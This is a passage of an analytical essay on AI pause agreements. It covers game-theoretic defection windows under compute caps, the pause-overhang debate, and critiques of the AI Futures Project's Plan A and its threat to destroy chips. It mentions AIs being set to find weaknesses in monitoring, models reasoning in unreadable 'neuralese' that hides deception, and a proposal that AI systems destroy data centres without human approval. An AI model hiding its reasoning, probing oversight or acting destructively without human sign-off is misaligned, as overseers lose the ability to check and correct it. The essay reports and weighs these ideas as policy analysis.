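The follower in the main example depends heavily on the leader, which makes the agreement last longer. Gan also tries followers that do more of their own research but are still six months behind and keeping pace when the pause begins. When diffusion provides 61% of initial progress, catching up would initially take 9.1 months, and the agreement lasts until month 8. At 41%, catching up would initially take 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts two and a half months. A follower that keeps pace without any diffusion would need only 6 months,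 so the agreement can't start.

If the follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion suggests the agreement would last only about five months.

When the countries are equal in capability as well, monitoring can deter a breach only if being slightly ahead isn't enough to win. Suppose a decisive lead means the progress of the first 12 months at full speed. After d months of pause, a secret programme would need

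12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

to gain that lead. The formula gives 12 months at the start and 7.02 after a year, and the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months of progress were enough, the window would be shorter than the critical 6.89 months from the first day.

The leader can cheat too. Gan keeps the leader's window at 12 months in the main example, but a secret programme in the leading country would also benefit from the extra chips. If the leader's window shrinks in the same way and 12 months of progress is decisive, the agreement again ends at month 12.4, because the follower would then have too little time to respond.

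The agreement's length also depends on the share of control the leader expects to win in a race. If the leader expects 55% rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. A pause may therefore hold longer if the country that is behind believes it would do well in a race.

### How far to trust the date

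Gan acknowledges choosing the payoffs. No evidence supports valuing survival at 1 and control at 4, and nobody knows what monitoring would cost in those units. Changing that cost by a factor of two determines whether the pause holds for most of its planned three years or never begins. The month 18.9 result illustrates how the parts of the model interact, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast.

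The chance of catastrophe in a race is also much lower in the game (40%) than in Gan's simulation of the scenario (80%). In the simulation, it falls to 2.3% if both countries complete a 36-month pause. A risk as high as 80% would weaken the agreement, because a leader who discovered a breach would rather wait than restart. The follower can work this out, so the threat of a restart would no longer deter it, however good the inspectors are.

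Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes believable again. By month 10.4 the response window is too short, so the agreement can hold for only about four months. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk rather than 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 5.3 months.

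These risk figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because it can then protect the world from the other country's systems. If those systems remain dangerous, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79% instead of 7%.

Part of the trouble is that in Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach can only restart its programme or wait. Real governments could also impose sanctions or attack a secret data centre. In its own scenario, the AI Futures Project relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips. This threat might be believable when a threat to race isn't, though it would bring other dangers.

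The game also covers only one review period. Countries can't renegotiate, and a cheat can't stop and hide again. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and discovering a breach on the last day of the window helps as much as discovering it on the first. In reality, a country that discovers a breach late might restart with almost no lead. But governments that expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to comply. Even within the game, both countries could still race, since neither would pause if it expected the other to advance. Gan shows when cooperation is possible but doesn't predict that it will happen.

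If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the frozen leader after a year. It then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. In the main example, then, a breakout matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance by gaining a military advantage before the leader restarts.

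### The compute a cheat would really have

The follower in the main example does as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. That figure is much too low for China as a whole. The AI Futures Project has discussed an American compute advantage of about five to one, although companies in both countries divide their chips among many projects. For a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute that is six months behind, Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion gives a catch-up time of 8.7 months. An agreement with that rival would last about five months at the main example's cost, and any diffusion would shorten it.

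For a secret programme, 1.7% is more plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But then a cheat's compute may not double every six months, because if inspectors follow new chips from the factory, the declared stock can grow quickly while the hidden stock barely changes. A government could seize its declared chips instead, but inspectors would probably notice at once, leaving the leader nearly the whole window to respond.

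The assumed growth rate of fourfold a year is also somewhat high, since the world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025. A rough rescaling of Gan's results suggests the agreement would last about four months longer at the slower rate. Epoch AI expects growth to slow further because larger build-outs take longer. One of its projections adds a year of lead time for every further tenfold increase in compute.

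In Gan's model, both countries stop capabilities research and nobody else makes progress, so the algorithmic overhang never grows and only the compute overhang shortens the window. If researchers kept finding better methods during the pause, legally or in secret, a defector would start with those too, and the window would be shorter still. Gan's case in which compute doubles every three months gives a rough idea of the effect. Compute then grows sixteenfold a year, about what a defector would gain if its chips quadrupled and better methods made each chip four times as useful for research. In that case, the agreement ends at month 10.9.

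### What holds whatever the payoffs

The window shrinks regardless of what countries value or what inspectors cost. Gan proves that if the two countries' AI capabilities stay frozen while the compute behind a potential secret programme keeps growing, the follower's catch-up time falls throughout the pause and eventually approaches zero. The proof assumes that a country's own research speeds up with compute, but not by any particular amount, and it holds however strongly better models speed up research. Bringing the rivals closer together or assuming a different decisive lead changes how fast the window closes, but in every case that starts with a window, it is shorter after two years.

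The proof requires the cheat's own research capacity to grow. If neither the hidden chips nor the methods improve, the catch-up time stays at 12 months, or whatever it was when the pause began. If research gains little from extra chips, the catch-up time falls slowly.

The visible gap is therefore a poor guide to the time left to respond. Suppose inspectors can reliably discover a secret programme within ten months. If a follower starts one on the first day of the pause, its discovery would leave the leader two months to respond before being overtaken. A year later, the gap and the inspectors' speed are unchanged, but a follower that started cheating then would overtake the leader about six weeks before the inspectors found out.

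## The pause-overhang argument and how it differs

Both Gan's model and the case for tightening start with someone breaking the cap. A better-known objection to AI pauses applies even if everyone complies. Chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, and developers can use them all at once when it ends. Progress is then faster than it would have been without a pause, so people have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

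The pause-overhang argument is about what happens when restraint ends. The defection argument is that restraint may not last, because a growing overhang makes a cap easier and more tempting to break.

### Progress held in store

In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers write, held a debate about pausing. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would harm alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. She reasoned that researchers make progress by testing a model, correcting what goes wrong and trying again. A pause would leave them testing old models, and a jump in capabilities afterwards would give them few chances to correct the new ones.

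Belrose expected that real pauses would not restrict hardware, because many industries need fast chips. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.5 years, a rate that would make it 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. She accepted that lifting the limits gradually would help, but doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule.

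Those figures cover only the price of computation. In the earlier example, where each year the chip stock triples and methods improve sixfold, a three-year halt at a fixed level of capability produces an overhang of about 5,800-fold. Belrose's doubling time gives 2.3-fold over the same period. Nearly all the difference comes from the chips companies buy and the methods researchers find during the pause, so the argument depends heavily on whether they keep doing both.

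In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) repeats this worry in a list of ways a pause could go wrong. He fears that lifting the limits would bring explosive advances to a society that has had no chance to get used to weaker systems. He doesn't oppose every pause. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, and to slow after about a year. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

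*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* reaches a similar view of early pauses. It describes a "critical window", a range of capabilities close enough to the danger for preparation to be most useful. A six-month pause before the window only postpones it, and if progress then returns quickly towards its old trend, developers may pass through the window faster than they would have without the pause. The harm is greatest when the pause ends just before the window, because if the window is still far off, developers will have used up the overhang by the time they reach it.

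The argument is still current. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (November 2026) called it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. He prefers "pacing", or adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that pausing was infeasible and undesirable, but he gave different reasons. He worried that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he thought that AI would bring great benefits and that developers could make it safe.

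### Does progress catch up?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 reply by RobertM, separates two claims. The first is that most alignment progress will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound after a pause will be so fast that researchers end up further behind, at the same level of capability, than they would have been without a pause.

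RobertM sets the first claim aside and disputes the second. Delay is the direct effect of a pause and overhang is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger needs a specific reason. A pause would also reduce demand for new chips, factories and researchers, so these inputs would grow more slowly. Some of the missing steps have to happen in order, however much developers spend. The rebound reduces useful time only if developers cover the last stretch faster than they would have without a pause. If that stretch would otherwise have taken two years, the rebound would do much harm only if developers used up the overhang within months.

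RobertM's reply about demand is strongest for a thorough pause. It is much weaker if governments stop only the largest training runs, because research on smaller models and demand for chips will largely continue.

Some opponents of pausing expect a lasting slowdown rather than a rebound. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) predicted that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, because investment depends on momentum and would be difficult to restart. Only the slow general improvement of chips would continue. If that is right, there would be little overhang to release when the pause ended. A state's secret programme might still keep growing, since it doesn't need private investors.

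There is little precedent to settle the matter, and Heninger (2023) concluded in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* that there are none.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if progress can catch up, at least in large part, and either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it. A limit could end suddenly if it expired without renewal, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it in alarm at a rival's progress, but none of these is inevitable. Full catch-up is unlikely because a paused industry would miss practice with large training runs and some of the money, staff and research help that each generation of AI provides for the next.

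The most likely result is a partial catch-up. A reply to Belrose's essay describes this as powerful AI arriving later, after a shorter "crunch time". Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more valuable a month near the end is than an earlier one.

Suppose dangerous AI is three years away and the last two of those years are the critical window. Governments pause AI development now for three years, and afterwards progress is twice as fast as before.

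| | Months before the window | Months inside it |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 12 | 24 |
| Three-year pause now, then double speed | 42 | 12 |
| Three-year pause now, then the old speed | 48 | 24 |
| Three-year pause as the window opens, then double speed | 12 | 48 |

With the rebound, an immediate pause gains 30 early months and loses 12 critical ones. The pause is worthwhile if a critical month is worth less than 2.5 early ones. Bostrom's account of where safety research goes fastest suggests a higher ratio, which would make the immediate pause a mistake. The problem would be its timing, because the same pause started as the window opens doubles the critical months despite the same rebound. The last of those months may be worth less than the first, since researchers will have done the easiest work by then.

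### One overhang, two triggers

Both arguments depend on the same gap, which developers could close after a pause and which makes defecting attractive during it, but they apply under different conditions.

| | Pause-overhang argument | Defection argument |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The limits end | Someone breaks them |
| If everyone complies | Still applies | Does not apply |
| If the limits never end | Does not apply | Still applies |
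| Who speeds up | Everyone, openly | One party, perhaps in secret |
| Chips that matter | The whole stock | Those the defector can use |
| What runs short | Time to correct mistakes | Time to respond to the breach |

If inspectors track new chips well, the jump at the end of the pause keeps getting bigger while a secret programme gains few chips. The programme can still gain from better methods.

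In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calculates how long a rogue project would take to catch up with a frozen leader. He uses an older estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He adds that methods might improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI systems did the research.

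The defection argument also depends on some country wanting to defect. Gan's payoffs make cheating attractive to any country that expects to get away with it, but Carlsmith doubts that the payoffs for AI must be like that. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence alone and 10% if both countries hold back. A country that rushes while its rival waits adds 40 percentage points to the risk of its own destruction, so it may well prefer to wait, even if no inspector is watching.

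A larger overhang doesn't tempt a country whose leaders believe in the danger, because it only shortens the time needed to take a gamble they consider bad. But leaders who don't believe in the danger see more to gain from breaking the cap each year, and Carlsmith acknowledges that one such leader can spoil the arrangement. The pause-overhang argument doesn't depend on motives in this way, since developers will use better chips and methods once the law allows it.

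Critics can fairly object that some AI development will continue despite a pause, or that a pause will lead to explosive progress when it ends, but these arguments can also weaken each other. Belrose expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, where AI would keep improving. The countries that had paused would later be catching up with the most advanced systems, so there would be less of a worldwide jump when the pause ended. The more AI development continues openly during a pause, the less overhang the pause builds up.

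Both arguments apply when a cap collapses. An honest country's main threat against a cheat is to restart its own programme, and doing so would release the overhang in the middle of a race, with no schedule and little trust. Bostrom mentions a more extreme case in which the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware. The cap would then end without anyone deciding to end it, because it would be unenforceable.

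Fear of the jump can keep a cap in place for too long. In the 2023 debate, opponents of a pause expected governments to anticipate the jump and extend the pause, which would make the jump larger. Bostrom compares one form of this delay to a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Each extension also gives anyone violating the cap more time.

### What each remedy does

| Remedy | Effect on the jump at the end | Effect on breaches before then |
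|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of chips and methods | Smaller | Slower and less rewarding |
| Lifting the limits gradually | Smoother | Little |
| Better monitoring | None, or larger | Easier to catch |
| Lowering the cap | Larger | More time needed to reach danger |
| Letting the cap rise slowly | Smaller | Less rewarding, but closer to danger |

Slowing the inputs is the only remedy here that clearly helps with both problems. Monitoring can even make the jump larger, because a well-policed cap lasts longer and more overhang accumulates beneath it.

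The standard response to a cap that weakens with age is to lower it, but this has a similar drawback. A lower cap forces a defector to start further back, but it also widens the gap that everyone could close once the limits were gone. People who worry mainly about cheating can therefore want to lower the cap while people who worry mainly about what happens when the limits end want to raise it.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours limits that rise slowly. These let developers use up some of the overhang as they go and reduce what a cheat would gain. But each rise also brings a cheat closer to a dangerous capability. A tax on compute works similarly. As AI gets more valuable, companies become willing to pay more, so the tax slows them less unless governments raise the rate.

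Slowing inputs by stopping new chip factories would hurt much of the economy, and doing so by limiting research would affect universities and start-ups. A narrower option is to limit the total compute that AI companies use for research and development. Only about a tenth of that compute goes to final training runs, and most of the rest goes to work such as the experiments that produce better methods.

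In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose something close to this. AI companies would disclose how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and the companies would move compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. The proposal would slow the growth of the algorithmic overhang but do much less about the compute overhang, because a company could quickly move the same chips back to capabilities research.

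Barnett argues that governments could preserve their ability to restrain AI at relatively small cost if they acted soon. Acting early would help with both problems.

### Caps that are meant to end

Almost nobody in this debate wants a cap to last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if built with anything like current methods, call for a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually, after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely. Carlsmith treats a global pause as a "way-station", a temporary state that needs a next step.

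A temporary cap can weaken with age and still work, because it has to hold only until it has served its purpose. Carlsmith expects a large coalition could use limits on compute to keep anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, perhaps considerably longer, especially if the limits became stricter as methods improved. He doubts it could do so for decades. The time gained may be enough for safety research done largely by AI systems, but it is probably too short for a plan that relies on enhancing human brains, which he expects to take more than ten years.

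Bostrom offers a formula for how long it is worth waiting. It counts only the interests of people alive today, who lose by delay because they might die before superintelligence could extend their lives. The best waiting time is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)] years,

where p is the risk of catastrophe if someone launched superintelligence today and s is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The other two terms are yearly death rates, 2.5% without superintelligence (m₀) and 0.07% with it (m₁). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile.

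Suppose p is 50%. The best wait is 1.7 years if safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, 3.9 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year, and 7.3 years if it cuts the risk by 20% a year. At 2% a year, the best wait is zero because waiting achieves too little.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high and suggests 0.75%, which would raise the 7.3 years to 12.7. He also gives great weight to future generations. He thinks delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, which he finds easy to believe for at least several years. He rejects the demand that developers prove their systems safe before a pause can end, because past some point waiting adds more danger from other sources, such as engineered pandemics, than it removes from misaligned AI.

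In the earlier example, a compute cap set a thousandfold below the danger level lasts 3.9 years if methods improve sixfold a year. That just covers the waiting time if safety work halves the risk every year, but only about half of it if safety work cuts the risk by a fifth each year. In the slower case, the parties would have to tighten the cap or restrict research. The formula also leaves out any danger from the rebound itself, so it makes a long pause that ends badly look better than it is.

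Carlsmith prefers a series of gates to one long pause. Developers could take each step once they met the safety standard for it, and restraint would continue at the new level. This releases the overhang a little at a time, but it could help anyone who is cheating. International reviewers would need to see how a new system worked, and the leading country would expect some of them to pass its secrets to a rival. Better methods would then reach covert projects sooner, and the restraint would not last as long. Within one country, a neutral regulator could review the systems, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft they don't build.

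A slower option is to keep raising the cap gradually until AI progress levels off on its own. The overhang would then shrink without a jump. But nobody knows when progress will level off, and the cap would have to stay in place until it did.

### When an expiry date is worth having

A scheduled end can remove the reward for cheating late in a pause, because the leader resumes development before a country that cheats can overtake it. With the catch-up times in Gan's main example, a country could gain by starting to cheat as late as about month 32 of a 36-month pause, but only until about month eight of an 18-month pause. In a 12-month pause, it could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart.

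An early end date also means a smaller jump. At eighteenfold growth a year, the overhang reaches about 76-fold after 18 months and 5,800-fold after 36. But the cap then lifts on a fixed day, whether or not anyone is ready. A cap with no end date might last until the safety work is finished, or it might collapse first and release a much larger overhang.

Let u be the chance that the work is unfinished when a cap expires, and q the chance that an open-ended cap collapses before the work is done. An expiry date is worth having if u times the harm of a scheduled release is less than q times the harm of a collapse. If u is 70% and q is 40%, a collapse must be more than 1.75 times as harmful as a scheduled release. That is plausible, since a collapse would come later and probably set off a race. If q is 10%, it must be more than seven times as harmful, which is harder to believe. This comparison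 leaves out the risk that an open-ended cap is never lifted, which worries Bostrom and makes an expiry date more attractive.

The case for setting an end date is strongest when the pause is short, comes late and has a specific task. Bostrom gives the example of American and Chinese projects that are almost level as they get close to building dangerous systems. The two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle, and use the time to solve critical safety problems.

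A date can also make sense if governments use the time to set up a longer-lasting agreement. Larsen and Dean want governments to use their one-year delay this way because they think it would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

The case is weakest for people who expect the work to take a long time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. His decision to resume depends mainly on what China does, which a fixed end date would ignore.

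Parties could set a date and agree to renew the cap if necessary, but this brings back part of the original problem, because a cheat who expects a renewal can still gain from starting late. If the cap lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it, any member can release the overhang by refusing. If it continues unless everyone agrees to end it, the date does little more than trigger a review.

As a compromise, the parties could agree in advance that if the cap is not renewed, it rises in steps over a year or two. Each step would reduce what a party could gain by cheating, and the overhang would not be released all at once. The steps would also bring everyone closer to the dangerous level, so the safety work would have to be finished before the last step.

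## Letting chips multiply under a software limit, or freezing them

The AI Futures Project's Plan A raises its cap in steps of this kind, but it lets the world's stock of AI chips grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. A country that broke the agreement near the end could use far more computing power than anyone had at the start, so the plan depends on a threat to destroy the chips if someone cheats. Some critics, including people who helped with the project, would rather limit the number of chips and let methods improve slowly.

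### How Plan A works

The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario with long supplements on how its parts would work. The team recommends the plan but doesn't expect it to happen. It forecasts superintelligence around 2030 if governments do nothing, and gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) gives a slightly lower range, 3–15%.

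The United States and China would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and put nearly all of them in data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies would keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. While the ceiling was held at the level of top human experts, the number of chips would keep growing, and developers would use the new ones mainly to run more copies of the permitted models. Astral Codex Ten describes billions of these AIs working on alignment. Around 2040, once governments were confident that the AIs were aligned, they would give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

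Unlike the research bans in the 2025 MIRI draft, the limit on software lets companies look for new methods, but they have to publish what they find, and regulators decide which methods are too dangerous to use. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, says that regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research and that anyone could inspect their evidence.

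Publication should slow research, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can use at once. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit. But being first still has advantages, and open research might attract more good researchers, who like to publish. Romeo Dean, a member of the team, has accepted that most of the slowing has to come from regulators.

### Why the team would rather add chips

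If developers working in the open make their training runs a hundred times more effective by using a hundred times as many chips, a secret programme gains nothing, because data centres can't leak. If they get the same improvement from better methods, those methods can leak and make the secret programme a hundred times more effective too.

Capability that comes from more chips may also be easier to make safe. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in ordinary written language, which people and other AIs can check for signs of deception. Developers who are short of chips have more reason to adopt "neuralese", a more efficient design in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read.

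Growth also helps keep the agreement popular. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and governments pay everyone a dividend from the wealth AI creates. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Those numbers may be far too optimistic, but even a much smaller dividend would give voters a reason to support the agreement, and a complete halt to AI would give them no such reason.

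The AI Futures Project prefers progress through chips only in an agreement that the parties can reverse by destroying the chips. It also accepts that methods will improve somewhat, since alignment research would probably produce better ones as a side effect.

### Dry tinder

Plan A halts software progress just before a software intelligence explosion, which would need no new chips, but lets the number of chips keep growing. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wood. If the agreement later fails, the AIs doing the research have far more chips to run on and to use for experiments, so the explosion goes faster than it would have without any agreement.

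Davidson takes the growth rates from the plan's supplement. The stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, a total of 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. One more year at the fast rate and six years at 0.2 add 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another 100-fold.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, 100 times the compute makes it about 25 times faster (5²), and 10,000 times makes it about 625 times faster (5⁴).

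| Agreement collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Explosion faster by | One that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | Two weeks |
| 2040, slowest growth | 2,500-fold | 240-fold | A day and a half |
| 2040, middle of the range | 10,000-fold | 625-fold | 14 hours |
| 2040, fastest growth | 40,000-fold | 1,600-fold | Five hours |

The last column assumes that nothing else delays the work, such as an experiment that takes a week however many chips are available. The speeds also depend on the fivefold estimate. Gan's square-root rule would instead give factors of 10 and 100, so a year's progress would take five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040, which still leaves governments very little time to respond.

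Kokotajlo gives a smaller estimate of the same danger. He told Rodriguez and Cox that countries might resume racing with one or even two orders of magnitude more compute than they would otherwise have had. On the supplement's figures, the increase would be two orders of magnitude if the cap collapsed in about 2033, and about four if it collapsed in 2040.

The forbidden methods add an algorithmic overhang. Companies would have had to publish them, so a defector could start using them almost at once. If they had the same effect as another tenfold increase in compute, the same rule would make an explosion five times faster again. People might also use some of the published methods to improve models that anyone can already download, and no regulator could stop them.

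Davidson expects that during the 2030s a growing number of companies and countries would have enough chips and good enough methods to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. A single secret explosion could produce superintelligence within a week. A government that suspected a rival of preparing one would be tempted to start its own first.

How much this increases the risk depends on how high the risk would be without an agreement. A faster intelligence explosion can hardly add to the risk if an explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could make an explosion possible. Davidson's argument should therefore worry moderate pessimists more than extreme ones.

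An independent review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, questions whether speed is a main cause of the risk. Researchers will learn more about alignment while the agreement lasts, so a later intelligence explosion might be safer even if it is faster. The AIs and people involved could also choose to go more slowly than their chips allow.

This reply is reasonable if the agreement ends in an orderly way, but less convincing if someone cheats, because a secret project has to finish before anyone discovers it. Kokotajlo himself thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed, since some safety measures take time. Ten years of alignment research would help little if a project skipped those measures to save a few days.

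### Threatening to destroy the chips

The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only as long as the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

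As Kokotajlo explained to Rodriguez and Cox, the aim is to get rid of the data centres that countries built under the agreement, so that if it collapses, the world returns roughly to where it started. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in the same amounts as before the agreement. These chips would give each side a fallback without adding to the overhang.

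In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi quotes Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin praising the idea. Many schemes for stopping AI would let a few powerful actors disarm people they dislike and exempt themselves. Under this one, any of a handful of actors could shut down the world's AI compute, but that actor's own chips would stop too.

The host countries may not cooperate. Friedman complains in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Another critic doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres there as targets for the United States. Zvi doesn't think this would be especially hard to solve if the host countries were paid enough.

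Davidson has larger doubts about whether a government could detect a breach quickly, whether it could destroy the chips quickly, and whether it would be willing to destroy them.

Detection has to be faster than the explosion. If an explosion took two weeks, inspectors who needed a week to discover it would leave their government another week to act. If it took 14 hours, they would discover it long after it was over. Even if they discovered it halfway through, they might be too late, because the cheating government could copy its new models and methods to a safe place before the bombs fell, and start the next race with a large lead. It could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though he admits that people trying to strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

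The AI Futures Project hopes that lie detectors will help here. In its scenario, they eventually become so reliable that a leader who refuses a test needs an excuse. The reviewer who questioned the danger of speed thinks there is about a 70% chance that the detectors will arrive in time.

Destroying the chips could take too long as well. A defector could prepare to disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to protect its data centres, and it might already have disabled the part of each chip that checks for messages. One remedy is to keep American forces away from Mongolia and the countries around it, and to apply similar rules to everyone else. This gets harder when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could destroy them all. The United States would have to trust China, which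 might be working with Europe, to destroy its share.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches first expects its enemy to launch in return. With compute destruction, the country that kept to the agreement would have to strike first. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. China would know this in advance, so the fear of retaliation would discourage it from punishing the cheating instead of discouraging the United States from cheating.

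China would also be weaker relative to the United States after the exchange. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. The chips in cold storage are still divided as they were before the agreement, with 80% belonging to the United States and 8% to China. After both sides had destroyed everything within reach, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China. Having cheated first, it might also have better models.

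By the same figures, the threat should work better against China, because if China cheated, the United States could improve its relative position by carrying out the threat. The arrangement is therefore least reliable against the United States, the country most likely to be ahead.

The destruction would have to include chip factories as well as data centres, because a cheat with intact factories would soon replace the data centres. If billions of robots could rebuild the factories, the robots would have to be destroyed too. Plan A puts the factories and robots in special zones that the other side can easily destroy, and by the late 2030s these zones would contain most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia got the American government to lift export controls on its chips. A president who wanted to destroy most of the economy would face far more resistance, and might have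 to decide within hours.

The messages to the chips offer a partial solution. A government that suspected a breach could stop sending them while it investigated, and start again if the alarm was false. This would be much easier than ordering an air strike. But its rival could stop sending messages in return, so even a short interruption would be expensive. Stopping the messages would also have no effect on a cheat who had disabled the check.

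Davidson suggests leaving the decision to very reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval if they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but also any chance for a person to notice a false alarm before most of two economies was destroyed. Governments might accept that if they trusted the AIs completely, but they need the agreement because they don't yet know how to build such AIs.

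### Freezing the chips

Davidson would prefer to start with governments banning new data centres and chip factories while developers slowly make AI more capable by improving methods. The compute overhang would stop growing, so a breach would be slower and governments would have less need for a threat they might not carry out.

He accepts that this gives up the advantages of adding chips. Permitted models would be harder to oversee if developers turned to unreadable designs to save compute, although someone will have to learn to align such designs eventually. The new methods would also leak to secret projects. Better security would help limit the leaks, as would favoring methods that work only in very large training runs. Developers could also design their methods and the permitted chips to work together, so that the methods ran badly on other chips.

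Someone at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario for months, proposed a similar idea called Plan A*. It keeps much of Plan A but restricts the supply of chips. Research continues, but more slowly, because researchers have less compute for experiments. The proposer thinks this alone would gain 15–30 years in many possible futures. A member of the AI Futures Project team replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

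The practical argument for restricting chips is that governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter imagined how regulators might deal with a new method. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics write to the American regulator that the model seems cleverer but does no better on standard tests. The regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about bias and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. Months later, signs emerge that it makes models more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war over a technical test score.

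The commenter doubts that such a system could slow research by more than a factor of two, and expects the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules to end up ahead. Plan A can work despite some of this, because most of the progress it permits comes from chips. But if companies adopted many new methods, the combination of those methods and so much compute would quickly push models past the ceiling.

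Davidson also argues that freezing chips while software advances is easier to reverse than letting chips multiply under a software limit. He isn't sure which approach is safer, so he would start with the freeze. If governments later find that they can't align the new designs, they can build more data centres, although this takes time. But if they have let chips multiply and find that they can't detect or destroy a cheat's data centres quickly enough, they have to persuade people to give up enormously valuable property.

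But Barnett pointed out that leaked methods can't be taken back. After ten years of slow progress in software, every secret project that had obtained the methods would still have them, however many data centres the governments built. Davidson's argument holds if the methods stay secret or are useless on a small scale. If they spread easily, starting with software closes off as many options as starting with chips.

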